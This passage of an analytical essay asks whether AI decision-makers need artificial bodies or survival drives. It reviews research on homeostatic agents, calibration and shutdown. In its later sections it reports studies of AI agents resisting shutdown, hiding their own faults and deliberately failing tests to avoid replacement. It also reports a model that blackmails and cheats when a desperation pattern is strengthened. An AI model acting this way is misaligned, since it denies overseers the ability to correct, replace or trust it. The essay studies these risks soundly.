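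Each model received eight consecutive frames from the middle of a clip, at 128 by 128 pixels. At 30 frames a second, that is about a quarter of a second of movement, in which an action such as sweeping a floor can be hard to recognise. The researchers acknowledge that so few frames may not contain enough information. The scores therefore reflect the limited video as well as the models, and two raters are too few to represent people in general.

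Nobody appears to have published a point-light recognition test of the models released in late 2026, so it is unknown whether they still mistake an upright dot figure for a constellation. The nearest recent evidence comes from *SOMA* (2026), which tested models on ordinary video of body movement filmed from the camera wearer's viewpoint. None matched people. The best model reached about 75 percent on questions about hand use, which a few frames can be enough to answer, but most models scored below 40 percent when they had to put events in order. Following a moving body over time was therefore still hard for the models tested in autumn 2026.

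### When the feedback arrives

Language models receive feedback from several sources that work at very different speeds. Suppose a bank gives a language model the job of loan officer.

Developers train a language model by having it predict text, measuring its errors and adjusting its internal weights to reduce them. They then set it tasks and reward good attempts. This feedback affects how the model handles similar cases later, roughly as the charming builder's default affected how the loan officer judged later applicants. But the officer's reaction changed the day she heard the news, while a model's weights normally stay fixed once it is in use. If it approves a loan in March and the borrower defaults in June, the default can change the weights only if someone records it and trains the model again. Even then, like the parole judge, the model can't learn from wrongful refusals, because the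 bank never finds out whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

Feedback during a task is much faster. An agent that writes software can run the program, read the error message and try again within seconds. The bank's agent could look up the builder's firm in the company register and discover that it closed last year. Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues describe a physical example, ELLMER, which connected GPT-4 to a robot with vision and force sensing so that the robot could make coffee and draw on plates. ELLMER still relied on control loops its engineers wrote by hand.

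Results from tools can correct a false belief about the borrower or a bug in a program, but only if the tool measures the right thing. If the register is out of date, the agent is like the thermostat whose sensor reads three degrees too high. The agent will check the register, find no discrepancy and approve the loan.

The agent usually keeps a written record of what it has done and seen, and rereads it before acting again. The record is available immediately and lets the model undo an earlier mistake in the same task. Kadambi and colleagues are broadly right that little else carries over from step to step. The danger is that language models are very good at continuing patterns, so the model may repeat its past actions when it should change course.

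### Two numbers to keep in range

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025, revised 2026) have already run an experiment much like the first test that Kadambi and colleagues propose. In *BioBlue*, they gave four simple control tasks to two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Each model did ten runs of 100 steps. At every step it received the rules, the full history, the current readings and its latest rewards, and answered with one or two numbers.

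In the easiest task, the model looked after a single level "inside the agent's body" by deciding how many potatoes to eat. With *H* for the level and *a* for the potatoes eaten, the rule was

*H*(next) = *H*(now) + *a* + a random whole number from −5 to 3.

The random part averaged −1, so the agent needed about one potato a step. It earned one point per potato, but if the level ended up more than ten units from the target, it lost ten points for every unit of the deviation. Both models mostly managed this well.

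The models did much worse with two independent levels. In one run, GPT-4o mini behaved sensibly for seven steps and then began to overfeed the second level. By step 99 it was consuming 325 units at a time, and the level was 10,984 above its target of 100. On that step, the model earned 325 points for eating and lost about 110,000 for the excess. It received both kinds of reward in writing at every step. It only had to answer zero and wait, which it did without difficulty when there was one level.

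Another task asked the models to divide ten units at each step between two goals, each with diminishing returns. Claude 3.5 Haiku started from unequal totals and had evened them out by step 7. From step 11 it gave all ten units to one goal, and the final totals were 1,076 and 154. Telling the models that balance was beneficial improved their performance, but some runs still failed.

In the remaining task, the models harvested a crop that regrew faster if they left more of it. Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much. GPT-4o mini let the crop reach its maximum and then harvested too little, repeating the sequence two, three, four for long stretches, though nothing in the task gave it a reason to.

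It is hard to say how often these failures happened, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose wanted to catalogue the kinds of failure and published annotated examples and the raw logs, but no overall failure rates. Some runs went well to the end. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a longer discussion by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, adds that models usually don't recover once they start to fail.

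The paper suggests that the model may be imitating itself, copying its recent actions instead of responding to the readings. If so, the written record of those actions acts as positive feedback, like a furnace that comes on because it was on a minute ago. The paper also suggests that training methods may add different rewards together so that maximizing one goal scores as well as balancing two. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

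BioBlue tests only part of what a body does. The prompt gave the level as text, so the model had to regulate it but not sense it. The models are also old. The team did most of the work at a hackathon in early 2025, and no one seems to have published a repeat with newer models. Vending-Bench, another test from early 2025 that Pihlakas and colleagues cite, had models run a simulated vending-machine business over very long stretches. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini turned a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that failed, with no clear connection to when its memory filled up. Together these results establish that a language model can understand a limit and still far exceed it, but not how often a model from late 2026 would do so.

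### Seeing for itself

A camera is the closest thing an AI system has to an independent check on its data. The image arrives immediately and doesn't depend on what anyone typed into a database. In principle, a system could use a picture of a playground to catch an entry that wrongly lists a school as a military building. But it has to interpret the picture correctly, and models still interpret pictures less reliably than they read text.

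*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) introduces 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One shows several mugs of coffee and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, so that a model can't do well by getting one version right. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested 18 models and measured how often a single answer was right and how often a model was right consistently, over repeated attempts and across the variants.

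The five best models got 96 to 98 percent of single answers right, but averaged 85.8 percent on the consistency measure. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on consistency, at 92.4 percent (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Random errors explain part of the gap between the two measures, since a system that is right 97 percent of the time and errs at random will get four answers in a row right about 89 percent of the time. Random errors still matter for high-stakes authority, because a system that makes thousands of decisions will get some of them wrong.

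Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers across the 18 models, and giving a model more time to reason helped far less with pictures than with text and symbols. This makes sense if the model makes its mistake when reading the image, since further reasoning then starts from a false description. *DominoBench* (2026) cites several studies that presented the same content as images and as text and found that models often did better with text.

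Models score much lower on a harder test. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,876 visual questions, each of which three people had independently answered correctly. The best of eight models, GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6 percent when it had three tries at each. It solved 27.5 percent of the counting questions and 83.4 percent of those that involved telling apart things that look alike.

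Neither figure is an error rate for everyday pictures, because Su and colleagues removed questions that models already answered reliably, and Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in testing. The two tests do establish that strong models in late 2026 still make mistakes that almost anyone would notice. A person who glanced at the mugs would be a useful check on the system, although she would be relying on sight rather than gut feeling.

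Models sometimes take in information but don't use it. *Mind the Temporal Gap* (2026) tested video models on driving footage and found their answers about motion unreliable. Simple programs that read the models' internal activity could often recover the motion that the answers got wrong. The study lacked a control using single or shuffled frames, so the programs may have relied partly on what individual frames looked like. The card-game patients who identified the bad decks and still lost similarly failed to use what they knew.

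### Whether a model registers its own doubt

Kadambi says in the UCLA Health release that AI systems "have no equivalent" of the body's signals of uncertainty. This part of the premise has the most evidence against it.

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next word, so it always has some numerical measure of uncertainty. Researchers judge the accuracy of this measure the way they would judge a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 percent of the days for which she predicts a 70 percent chance of rain. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. They also trained a model to predict, before answering, whether it knew the answer, but its predictions were less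 well calibrated on unfamiliar kinds of task.

Training a language model to be an assistant can make its confidence a less reliable guide to its accuracy. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the two on a set of exam questions. The average gap was under one percentage point after the initial training on text, and about seven after the further training that turned the model into an assistant.

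Developers also score models in a way that rewards guessing over admitting uncertainty. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a model with a 10 percent chance of being right will score higher on average by guessing. *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) makes this argument and compares two OpenAI models on short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, declined to answer 1 percent of the questions, got 75 percent wrong and got 24 percent right. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined 52 percent, got 26 percent wrong and got 22 percent right. If the newer model had declined at random, it should have lost about half its correct answers too, so it was probably declining mostly where it would have been wrong. This suggests that a model without a body can have a signal of uncertainty that changes its behaviour.

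A simpler signal is whether a model gives the same answer when asked the same question several times. If its answers disagree, at least one is wrong, and the developer can make the system stop there. The best models on Humanity's First Exam failed mostly through inconsistency, so this check would probably catch a fair number of their errors. It wouldn't catch an error that the model repeats every time.

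Models are much less dependable when they describe their own internal states. In Anthropic's *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models* (2025), Jack Lindsey planted the pattern of activity for a particular concept inside a model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time under the best settings, and almost never reported one when Lindsey had planted nothing. Some of its reports therefore depended on its internal state, but it missed most of the planted concepts, so an overseer should give little weight to a model's assurance that all is well.

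Other internal patterns affect how much risk a model takes, whether or not they appear in its self-reports. In slot-machine experiments that Pihlakas and colleagues cite, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) found that models went bankrupt substantially more often when they could choose their own targets and bet sizes. They also identified internal features linked to risky and safe choices, and found that these features controlled the model's behavior, not only the wording of the prompt.

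*Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (Anthropic, 2026) reports something closer to an emotion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had patterns that corresponded to emotions such as desperation and calm. When researchers strengthened the desperation pattern, the model became more likely to blackmail someone in a staged scenario and to cheat on programming tasks it couldn't solve. These patterns do not supply the missing safety system. Strengthening desperation made behaviour worse, much as negative words worsened people's play in the card game. The patterns also mostly followed whatever was emotionally relevant in the passage at hand rather than a lasting condition.

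### How much of the premise holds

Current AI systems have an internal signal of uncertainty. It is often informative, and developers can train a model to act on it by declining to answer. Whether a given system does so depends on its training and on the rules around it, so a bank or a hospital can't assume that it will.

It is harder to establish whether a model's doubt persists. Studies of calibration mostly concern single questions, and a model that declines one doubtful question may not become more careful over the next fifty. A surgeon's fatigue stays with her until she rests, but nobody has shown that a language model's doubt builds up similarly over a long task. The emotion patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggest that some of its internal states don't last. BioBlue is the most direct evidence on this question, but it needs repeating on current models before anyone relies on it to argue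 either way.

The premise is strongest where it concerns the system's own condition. The models in BioBlue deteriorated within one long task, which Pihlakas and Kuriakose cautiously compare to human stress, boredom or fatigue. A surgeon in that state would at least feel tired, even if she kept operating. GPT-4o mini kept answering in the same format, with larger and larger numbers, until the run ended at step 100. A model that starts afresh with each patient does not build up fatigue over a hundred patients, so it hardly needs a fatigue signal between them.

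## Machines built to regulate an internal state

The language models in BioBlue had an internal level only because a prompt described one. Other researchers have built small agents whose only motivation is to keep such a level steady. These agents are useful for the argument about bodies because an experimenter can add or remove one part of the artificial body and see whether the behaviour changes.

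### Reward as relief

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. After each action the program receives a number, called the reward, and it learns to act in ways that get more reward. Designers usually base the reward on something in the outside world, such as winning a game. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) instead bases it on an animal's internal state.

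An animal in their theory has an internal state, such as its blood sugar and temperature, and a set point for each variable. The drive, *D*, measures how far the state is from the set point. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

*r* = β(*D* before − *D* after)

The constant β only sets the scale. Suppose a robot's battery is at 40 percent and its set point is 70. Charging to 60 cuts the drive from 30 to 10, so with β at 1 the robot earns a reward of 20. If the battery had started at 70, the same charge would have taken it to 90, for a reward of −20. Similarly, an animal values food more when it is hungry.

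Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent which maximises this reward also minimises its total deviation from the set point, provided that it discounts later rewards, meaning it gives them less weight. Without discounting, a later fall in drive fully cancels out any earlier rise, so a plan that lets the state swing widely and return scores the same as one that keeps it steady. Such an agent would lose no total reward by briefly heating the room of medicine to 30 degrees.

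The agent can also learn to act before an error occurs. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which animals got a signal and then an injection of alcohol, which lowered their body temperature. Over eight days the drop gradually disappeared, because the animals had begun to warm themselves at the signal. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the signal without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. The loan officer's stomach also reacts early, but its reaction would be wrong if charming builders stopped defaulting.

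### A penalty for leaving the safe range

Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, keeps the ordinary task reward and subtracts a penalty from it:

reward = task reward − λ × penalty for leaving safe internal ranges

Each internal variable, such as battery charge or motor temperature, has a range it should stay within, and λ sets how much the penalty for leaving it matters compared with the task. For each minute of lifting, a care robot might earn 10 points and, with λ at 1, lose one point for every degree its motors are above 60. It would keep lifting at 65 degrees, where it gains a net 5 points a minute, but would do better to rest at 75, where it loses a net 5.

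Candia-Rivera suggests that subtracting a penalty for internal instability from the task reward may stop success at the task from making up for severe instability. Subtraction can't guarantee that, because the reward can still exceed the penalty. If lifting earns 100 points a minute and overheating loses fewer, the robot will run its motors at 150 degrees. His full design adds a separate layer that enforces hard limits, and that layer would have to provide most of the protection.

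Many machines already measure their own state, but Candia-Rivera calls a reading that doesn't affect control "telemetry". By his criteria, a signal is interoceptive if it represents the system's condition relative to limits the system must stay within, influences which actions the system chooses, and helps regulate the system over several timescales, both by anticipating trouble and by correcting it. The physical source doesn't matter, so an estimate of uncertainty can qualify. If a language model declines a question because it is uncertain, its uncertainty estimate meets the second criterion, but it fails the third if it has no effect on anything the model does afterwards.

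His main example is an assistant for people with dementia. One variable it regulates is an estimate of how confused the user is. When the assistant predicts rising confusion, it slows down, simplifies the task or drops it. This design choice makes the user's condition part of the assistant's "internal" state. He proposes the framework but reports no experiment on it.

### Two agents and one supply of food

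Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested the effect of that choice. They based their simplest task on experiments in which a capuchin monkey with food shared it with another monkey through a mesh. One simulated agent, the holder, has food, and the other, the partner, can do nothing. Each agent's energy is either High or Low. At every step a High agent has a 0.1 chance of dropping to Low, and a Low agent stays Low until it gets food. The holder can EAT, which makes its own energy High, or PASS, which makes the partner's energy High. The game ends if either agent stays Low for ten steps in a row.

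The drive is −ln *P\**, where *P\** measures how desirable a state is. Yoshida and Man set *P\** at 0.95 for High and 0.05 for Low, so the drive is about 0.05 in the High state and 3.00 in the Low state.

Suppose the holder is High and the partner is Low. If the holder eats, it is sure to stay High, with a drive of 0.05, and the partner stays Low. If it passes, the partner becomes High, but the holder has a 0.1 chance of dropping to Low, so its expected drive is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 3.00, or about 0.35. A holder that counts only its own drive therefore eats, however hungry the partner is.

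Yoshida and Man then used homeostatic coupling, a design in which another agent's distress counts as a disturbance of one's own internal state. They added the partner's drive to the holder's, multiplied by a weight *w*:

*D* = *D* of holder + *w* × *D* of partner

| Choice | Holder's expected drive | Partner's drive | Total if *w* = 0 | Total if *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAT | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.05 | 1.55 |
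| PASS | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

Passing adds about 0.29 to the holder's expected harm and removes about 2.94 from the partner's, so passing is the better choice when *w*, the weight on the partner's harm, exceeds about 0.1. The paper sets *w* to 0.5. The threshold matches the holder's risk because passing exposes the holder to a 0.1 chance of the same harm that the partner is certain to escape. If the risk were 0.6, a weight of 0.5 would be too low.

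They trained small neural networks to play the holder in four conditions, 20 times each:

- With neither observation nor coupling, the holder rarely passed food and the games stayed short.
- With observation alone, it could read the partner's energy but did no better.
- With coupling alone, it couldn't see the partner's energy but passed food often, and both agents lasted a long time.
- With both, the agents also lasted a long time, and the holder was more likely to pass when the partner was Low.

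The holder with coupling alone fed its partner blindly, which makes sense given the same arithmetic. With *w* at 0.5 and its own energy High, it should pass once the chance that the partner is Low exceeds about 11 percent.

Observing a partner's state did not lead agents to share food because, as Yoshida and Man's analysis shows, an agent with no stake in its partner always does best by eating the food it holds. Better information can't change that. Similarly, a fraudster may be very good at noticing that a customer is frightened and still cheat them.

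The pattern held in two harder worlds, where only coupled agents learned to help. In one, the holder had to fetch food and carry it to the partner. In the other, both agents could move around a field, and accidents occasionally left one unable to move until the other fed it.

In a further experiment, the holder had to infer the partner's energy from an outward "expression" made up of five numbers. It learned to do this by studying how its own expression changed with its own energy, and coupled holders then learned to share. But both agents turned energy into expression by the same rule. A machine doesn't share a frightened patient's physiology, so it would need another way to learn what the patient's face means.

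### What the artificial body supplied

The holder regulated its own internal state in all four conditions, but in two of them it kept eating while its partner starved. Self-regulation alone produced self-interest, so an artificial body doesn't by itself supply concern for others. Anyone who hopes for such concern has to explain what would couple the machine's internal state to the state of others.

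The same arithmetic suggests that concern doesn't need a body either. If a designer removes the holder's own drive from the formula and leaves only the partner's, the holder's best next move is always to pass the food. That agent would soon run out of energy, after which nobody would get fed, so self-regulation is useful for keeping the agent running, but it isn't the source of the helping.

An agent is vulnerable if its internal state can deteriorate and so damage its ability to look after itself. Christov-Moore and colleagues argue for building vulnerability into machines, and Yoshida and Man describe their agents as vulnerable. But in Yoshida and Man's food-sharing game, an agent holding food can eat as easily in the Low state as in the High state, so its state doesn't affect what it can do until the game ends. The agents are fully vulnerable only in the open field, where they can't move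 when their energy gets very low. Coupled agents helped in both settings, so coupling can produce help without much vulnerability.

In Yoshida and Man's formula, coupling is more or less a reward for helping, since the agent earns reward when its partner's drive falls. Sanyal (2026) tried to separate the two in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*. His agent doesn't learn. It simulates its possible futures and scores them only on its own predicted internal state, which the partner's distress has already disturbed. The agent stopped helping when he cut the coupling or fed it the wrong partner's energy, but kept helping after a sham cut. This is good evidence that the coupling produced the helping, though the partner gets the same food whether the designer uses coupling or a direct reward.

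### The price of helping

Sanyal's agent switched from eating to passing only when the coupling weight reached about 0.91, roughly nine times the threshold in Yoshida and Man's game. The gap comes largely from how much the holder gives up by helping. Sanyal's holder finished with 0.79 units of energy and its partner with 0.19 if the holder ate, compared with 0.54 and 0.44 if it passed. By passing, the holder gave up 0.25 for certain so that its partner could have 0.25 more, and a one-for-one trade needs a weight near 1. Yoshida and Man's holder risked only a tenth of what its partner gained. Sanyal's exact figure also depends on how his agent scores its internal state. Neither threshold is a general measure of how much an agent has to care.

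In a longer task, Sanyal's holder had to collect food at one end of a corridor and carry it past a hazard to the partner at the other. When the task used little energy, the holder helped at every weight Sanyal tried from 0.25 to 1. Helping left the holder with 0.605 units of energy instead of 0.745, and the partner with 0.27 instead of 0.02. When the task used a medium or large amount of energy, the holder did not help at any weight up to 1.

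Sanyal's tasks are tiny and his partners passive, so his results don't predict how such an agent would behave in a hospital. But if the safety mechanism failed the same way there, the agent would stop helping during shortages, when the hospital most needs help, and tests on quiet days wouldn't reveal the problem.

### A reason to resist being stopped

The main objection to giving machines a survival drive is that a machine protecting its own continued operation has a reason to prevent people from stopping or reversing its decisions. High-stakes authority is tolerable partly because somebody can correct it in these ways.

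A version of this worry applies to machines without bodies. Most goals are easier to achieve for an agent that is still running. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) proves that, in a class of simplified environments, the best strategy for most reward functions is to avoid shutdown. As a rough illustration, suppose an agent can end up in any of ten conditions, one of which is "off". If its preferences are random, it will prefer "off" to all the others only a tenth of the time. According to the paper, trained systems are rarely optimal, and the theorem doesn't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

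A survival drive would make this worse. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) distinguishes an agent that preserves itself as a means to another goal from one that treats self-preservation as an end in itself. The first has no reason to resist shutdown once its job is finished or a replacement can do it, but the second always has one. Candia-Rivera accepts that a machine with signals resembling self-preservation might put its own stability ahead of the user, avoid demanding work or stop early. It might also learn to improve its internal readings at the user's expense. He proposes limits on the internal drives, external rules that override them, and regular audits.

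AI agents already show some of this behaviour. In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models through nearly 7,000 simulated episodes in which a person left the agent to carry out a decision about itself, such as shutting down or reporting its own mistake. The agent resisted in 26.4 percent of episodes, with responses ranging from hesitating to blocking the step, and the rate varied from 4 to 64 percent across models. In 70 percent of the episodes where the agent resisted, what the person needed never happened.

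In one scenario especially relevant to high-stakes work, a hospital pharmacy agent has to report that its own dose checks are faulty, and the report will get it deactivated. Agents resisted reporting their own faults at the second-highest rate among nine types of decision. Later corrections depend on that report, so an agent that withholds it prevents them even if it never interferes with its off switch.

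Zhang and colleagues attribute the incentive to the agent's objective rather than to a survival instinct, and some of their results fit that well. A coding agent told to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10 percent of episodes, but it resisted in 54 percent when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Other results look more like self-protection. Agents deliberately failed a test in 24 percent of episodes when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, against 5 percent when the score had no such consequence. Resistance blocked the outcome in 24 percent of episodes when the threat was permanent deletion, and in 12 percent when it was restriction.

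Other tests find less resistance. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted stop requests into recorded software work and gave seven models a way to check whether the requests were genuine. The models failed to comply between 0.8 and 3.6 percent of the time, depending on the kind of work. Without the check, the rate for one model on one set of tasks rose from 0 to 23 percent, so some apparent resistance may be reasonable suspicion. The models that obeyed genuine requests most reliably also tended to be the easiest to stop with fake ones.

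Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that evidence exists but has serious limitations, chiefly that artificial tests may not predict behaviour in real use. The rating does not imply that the risk is small.

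### Regulation without self-preservation

Several replies dispute that having goals leads an agent to resist shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have many goals, including respect for what people want, and that these can outweigh staying on. He also thinks unclear instructions explain a good deal of the resistance. In one experiment he discusses, three models kept working after a shutdown warning 88 to 95 percent of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 2 percent or less for two of them but only to 72 percent for the third. Google DeepMind researchers then eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by telling them exactly how to shut themselves down. Unclear instructions are a less convincing explanation for the agents that failed a test on purpose.

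Thorstad also examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses its off button will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing it. A machine closely fits that description if being off means a large deviation in the internal state it regulates. But one assumption is that the agent cares only about what happens after it tampers with the button, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent that minds the tampering itself.

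*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) proposes a different way to keep a machine from resisting shutdown, which is to make it unsure what people want. Suppose a robot thinks its plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to its owner. Going ahead is worth 0 on average. Letting a sensible owner decide is worth 5, because the owner will allow the plan only if it is good, so the robot does better by leaving the off switch working. This works because the robot has no stake of its own. If a survival drive made being switched off worth −12 to the robot, deferring to the owner would be worth −1 on average (half of 10 minus half of 12). Bypassing the owner would still be worth 0, so the robot would do better to bypass the owner.

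How the designer scores being switched off strongly affects whether an agent avoids it. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied an ideal agent that knows its environment perfectly and for which death is worth exactly zero. The agent avoids certain death if all its other rewards are positive and seeks it if they are all negative. Such an agent with only Candia-Rivera's penalties, and no task reward, would never be worse off for being switched off.

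Yoshida and Man's game ended for both the holder and the partner when the partner starved, yet the uncoupled holder never learned to share. A holder that always eats stays at High. Since its reward is the *drop* in drive, it earns nothing from then on and loses no reward when the game ends.

Martin and colleagues also found that an ideal learner grows more confident that its surroundings are safe each time it survives a danger, whatever the true risk, because it can't learn from its own death. The player who has drawn 200 pleasant cards from a deck with one catastrophic card is in much the same position. Mortality may motivate an agent to be careful, but the agent can't reliably learn from its own survival how careful to be.

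Designers can also try to make an agent indifferent to shutdown by adjusting its rewards, as *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) considers going further and giving the agent the goal of being shut down. He warns that the agent might then make major changes to the world to ensure that it is shut down.

A machine can regulate some internal variables without guarding its own existence. A designer could give it a lasting measure of doubt that falls when it stops or asks for help, and attach no value to whether it stays on. Shutting down would then be one way to return doubt to its set point. This seems the most sensible version of an artificial body for a system with authority, but it gives up what some advocates value most, that the machine would have something to lose.

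### From toy worlds to large models

Yoshida and Man's food-sharing agents were tiny networks that learned only from their own drive. A large language model is trained on text that includes a great deal about people helping each other, so seeing distress may be enough to prompt it to help. The agents that protected the clinic's notes had no coupling term for the clinic's patients, but they behaved very differently when other people stood to lose. Sanyal likewise cautions that his result shows only that observation was useless in his controller.

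Survival games for language models only partly bridge the gap. *The Energy Society* (2026) deducts energy from agents for all text they generate and deactivates them when they run out, but the energy exists only in the simulation, and the paper says it uses "survival" only as an analogy. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) found that agents' compliance with an order to fetch treasure fell from 100 to 33 percent when the route crossed lethal zones. The paper attributes this to a survival instinct, but dying on the way would also prevent an agent from delivering the treasure, so the agents could have refused because the task was likely to fail.

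The toy worlds are more reliable for working out what a given reward implies than for predicting how real systems will behave. An agent trained only on its own condition has no reason to help anyone else, and one that also counts others' distress will help only while the loss to itself is small enough. Both points should hold for a large model to the extent that its training rewards those things. Each agent in the toy worlds also has only one partner. A system that ranks forty emergency patients would need a weight for each, and choosing those weights is the ordinary moral problem of triage, which internal regulation does not solve.

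A more direct test would be to train a large model with a lasting internal variable tied to people's welfare, and compare it with the same model trained to help them without that variable. If the two behaved alike under heavy load, the artificial body would have added nothing.

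## Whether a decision-maker must have something to lose

The case for giving machines something to lose contains two claims that people often confuse. The first is that fear of harm makes decision-makers careful. The second is that only a being that can suffer, or that others can punish, may rightly decide whether someone lives, goes free or gets treatment. Either claim could be true without the other. Being able to suffer and die does not guarantee that a dictator will be careful. A machine that felt nothing might be extremely careful, and people could still reasonably object to its sentencing them.

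### The comparison with sociopaths

Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing antisocial robots*, make the best-known case for the claim about behaviour. The group includes Damasio, Iacoboni and Kingson Man, who later worked on the food-sharing agents. They worry about machines that can model feelings but can't come to harm. Such a machine could recognise that a patient is frightened and find soothing words without being affected by the fear. They liken this to sociopathy and want to prevent it by making machines vulnerable, so that the machines share people's distress as well as detect it.

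In *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, an article from the University of Southern California, Crable writes that human sociopaths at least fear repercussions for themselves, while AI systems fear neither pain nor death.

Clinicians usually measure psychopathy, a closely related condition, with a checklist that scores two groups of traits. The first covers charm, coldness and lack of remorse, and the second covers impulsiveness and a record of antisocial behaviour. Patrick Kennealy and colleagues pooled studies of 10,555 people in 2010 and found that the first group barely predicted violence. Its separate effect was 0.11, on a scale where 0.2 counts as small, compared with 0.40 for the second group. This is evidence against the idea that indifference to suffering is what makes psychopaths dangerous. David Vachon and colleagues reviewed research on empathy and aggression in adults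 in 2014 and found a correlation of −0.11, which means that differences in empathy accounted for only about 1 percent of the differences in aggression.

These studies mostly count assaults and similar acts, so they would miss a cold administrator who wrongly cuts off thousands of people's benefits. Still, they make it hard to argue that a decision-maker who doesn't feel other people's pain is bound to hurt people.

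Crable's point about fear is only partly right. In a 1957 experiment, David Lykken had people learn a long sequence of lever presses in which some of the wrong levers gave an electric shock. Psychopathic inmates learned the sequence about as well as the comparison group but were worse at avoiding the shocks. When Schmauk tried other penalties in 1970, psychopaths avoided the wrong lever well if it cost them money. They seem to have had little fear of pain but responded to a loss they cared about. If AI systems are at all similar, a penalty can restrain them without hurting, as long as they treat it as a loss.

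The comparison also leaves out sociopaths' self-interest. A con man is dangerous because he wants his victim's savings and doesn't mind ruining her. Yoshida and Man's uncoupled holder had the same combination of self-interest and indifference. A system with no interests of its own lacks the self-interest, so giving it a survival drive without coupling it to anyone else's welfare would make it more like a sociopath.

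Roshni Lulla, a doctoral student at the university, has been testing how easily chatbots take on psychopathic, Machiavellian or narcissistic personas. According to Crable, they do so with little prompting and often go further than the prompt asked, while strongly pro-social prompts only make them neutral. This asymmetry is worrying, but it suggests that a model's character depends heavily on its instructions, which is a different problem from being sociopathic by nature.

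### Petrov's false alarm

Nuclear crises ought to be the best place to see how fear affects decisions, because a mistake could kill the person who makes it. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received signals from Soviet early-warning satellites. The system reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Petrov had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and he told them it was a false alarm.

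David Hoffman interviewed Petrov for *The Washington Post* in 1999 and later told the story in his book *The Dead Hand*. Petrov told him, "I had a funny feeling in my gut," and because of that remark people often cite him as an example of what a machine would lack. But he also gave Hoffman reasons. His training had taught him to expect a massive first strike, and he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He knew the satellite system was new and its builders had rushed it into service. The operators who checked the satellites' optical images couldn't see a missile. Ground radar hadn't confirmed the attack either, although it couldn't have until the missiles rose above the horizon some minutes later.

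A programmer could have written most of this down as rules, such as treating a warning of only a few missiles as unconfirmed until radar detects them too. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds, an error that an independent sensor could expose. Petrov's gut feeling is harder to assess. He put the odds at about even, so his reasons alone may not have settled the matter. But he was describing the night 16 years later, and what he called a feeling may have been his grasp of those reasons all at once, as Rolls would expect.

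Stanislav Petrov's fear for his own life didn't clearly favor either passing the warning on or dismissing it. He could have died in a war started by a false warning he passed on, or in a real attack he had dismissed. His career gave him a reason to pass the warning on, since nobody could have blamed him for believing the computer. Investigators later reprimanded him for not keeping his log up to date.

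Petrov didn't have authority over the launch. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said that no decision to use nuclear weapons could have been based on a single source of data. The mission had an obvious interest in saying so, and nobody can know how frightened leaders would have reacted to a confirmed warning. Soviet intelligence officers were already looking for signs of a surprise American attack, and three weeks before the false alarm a Soviet pilot had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. Fear may have made Petrov hesitate, but fear among Soviet leaders also made the false alarm so dangerous.

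Another weakness of feelings when the stakes are this high is that they don't grow in proportion to the number of victims. The psychologist Paul Slovic calls this "psychic numbing". Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI systems could amplify such blind spots in the people they advise.

### Nuclear crises played by language models

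Researchers simulate nuclear crises because they can't run controlled experiments on real ones. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five language models, all now long out of date, run invented countries. All five escalated in some form and tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

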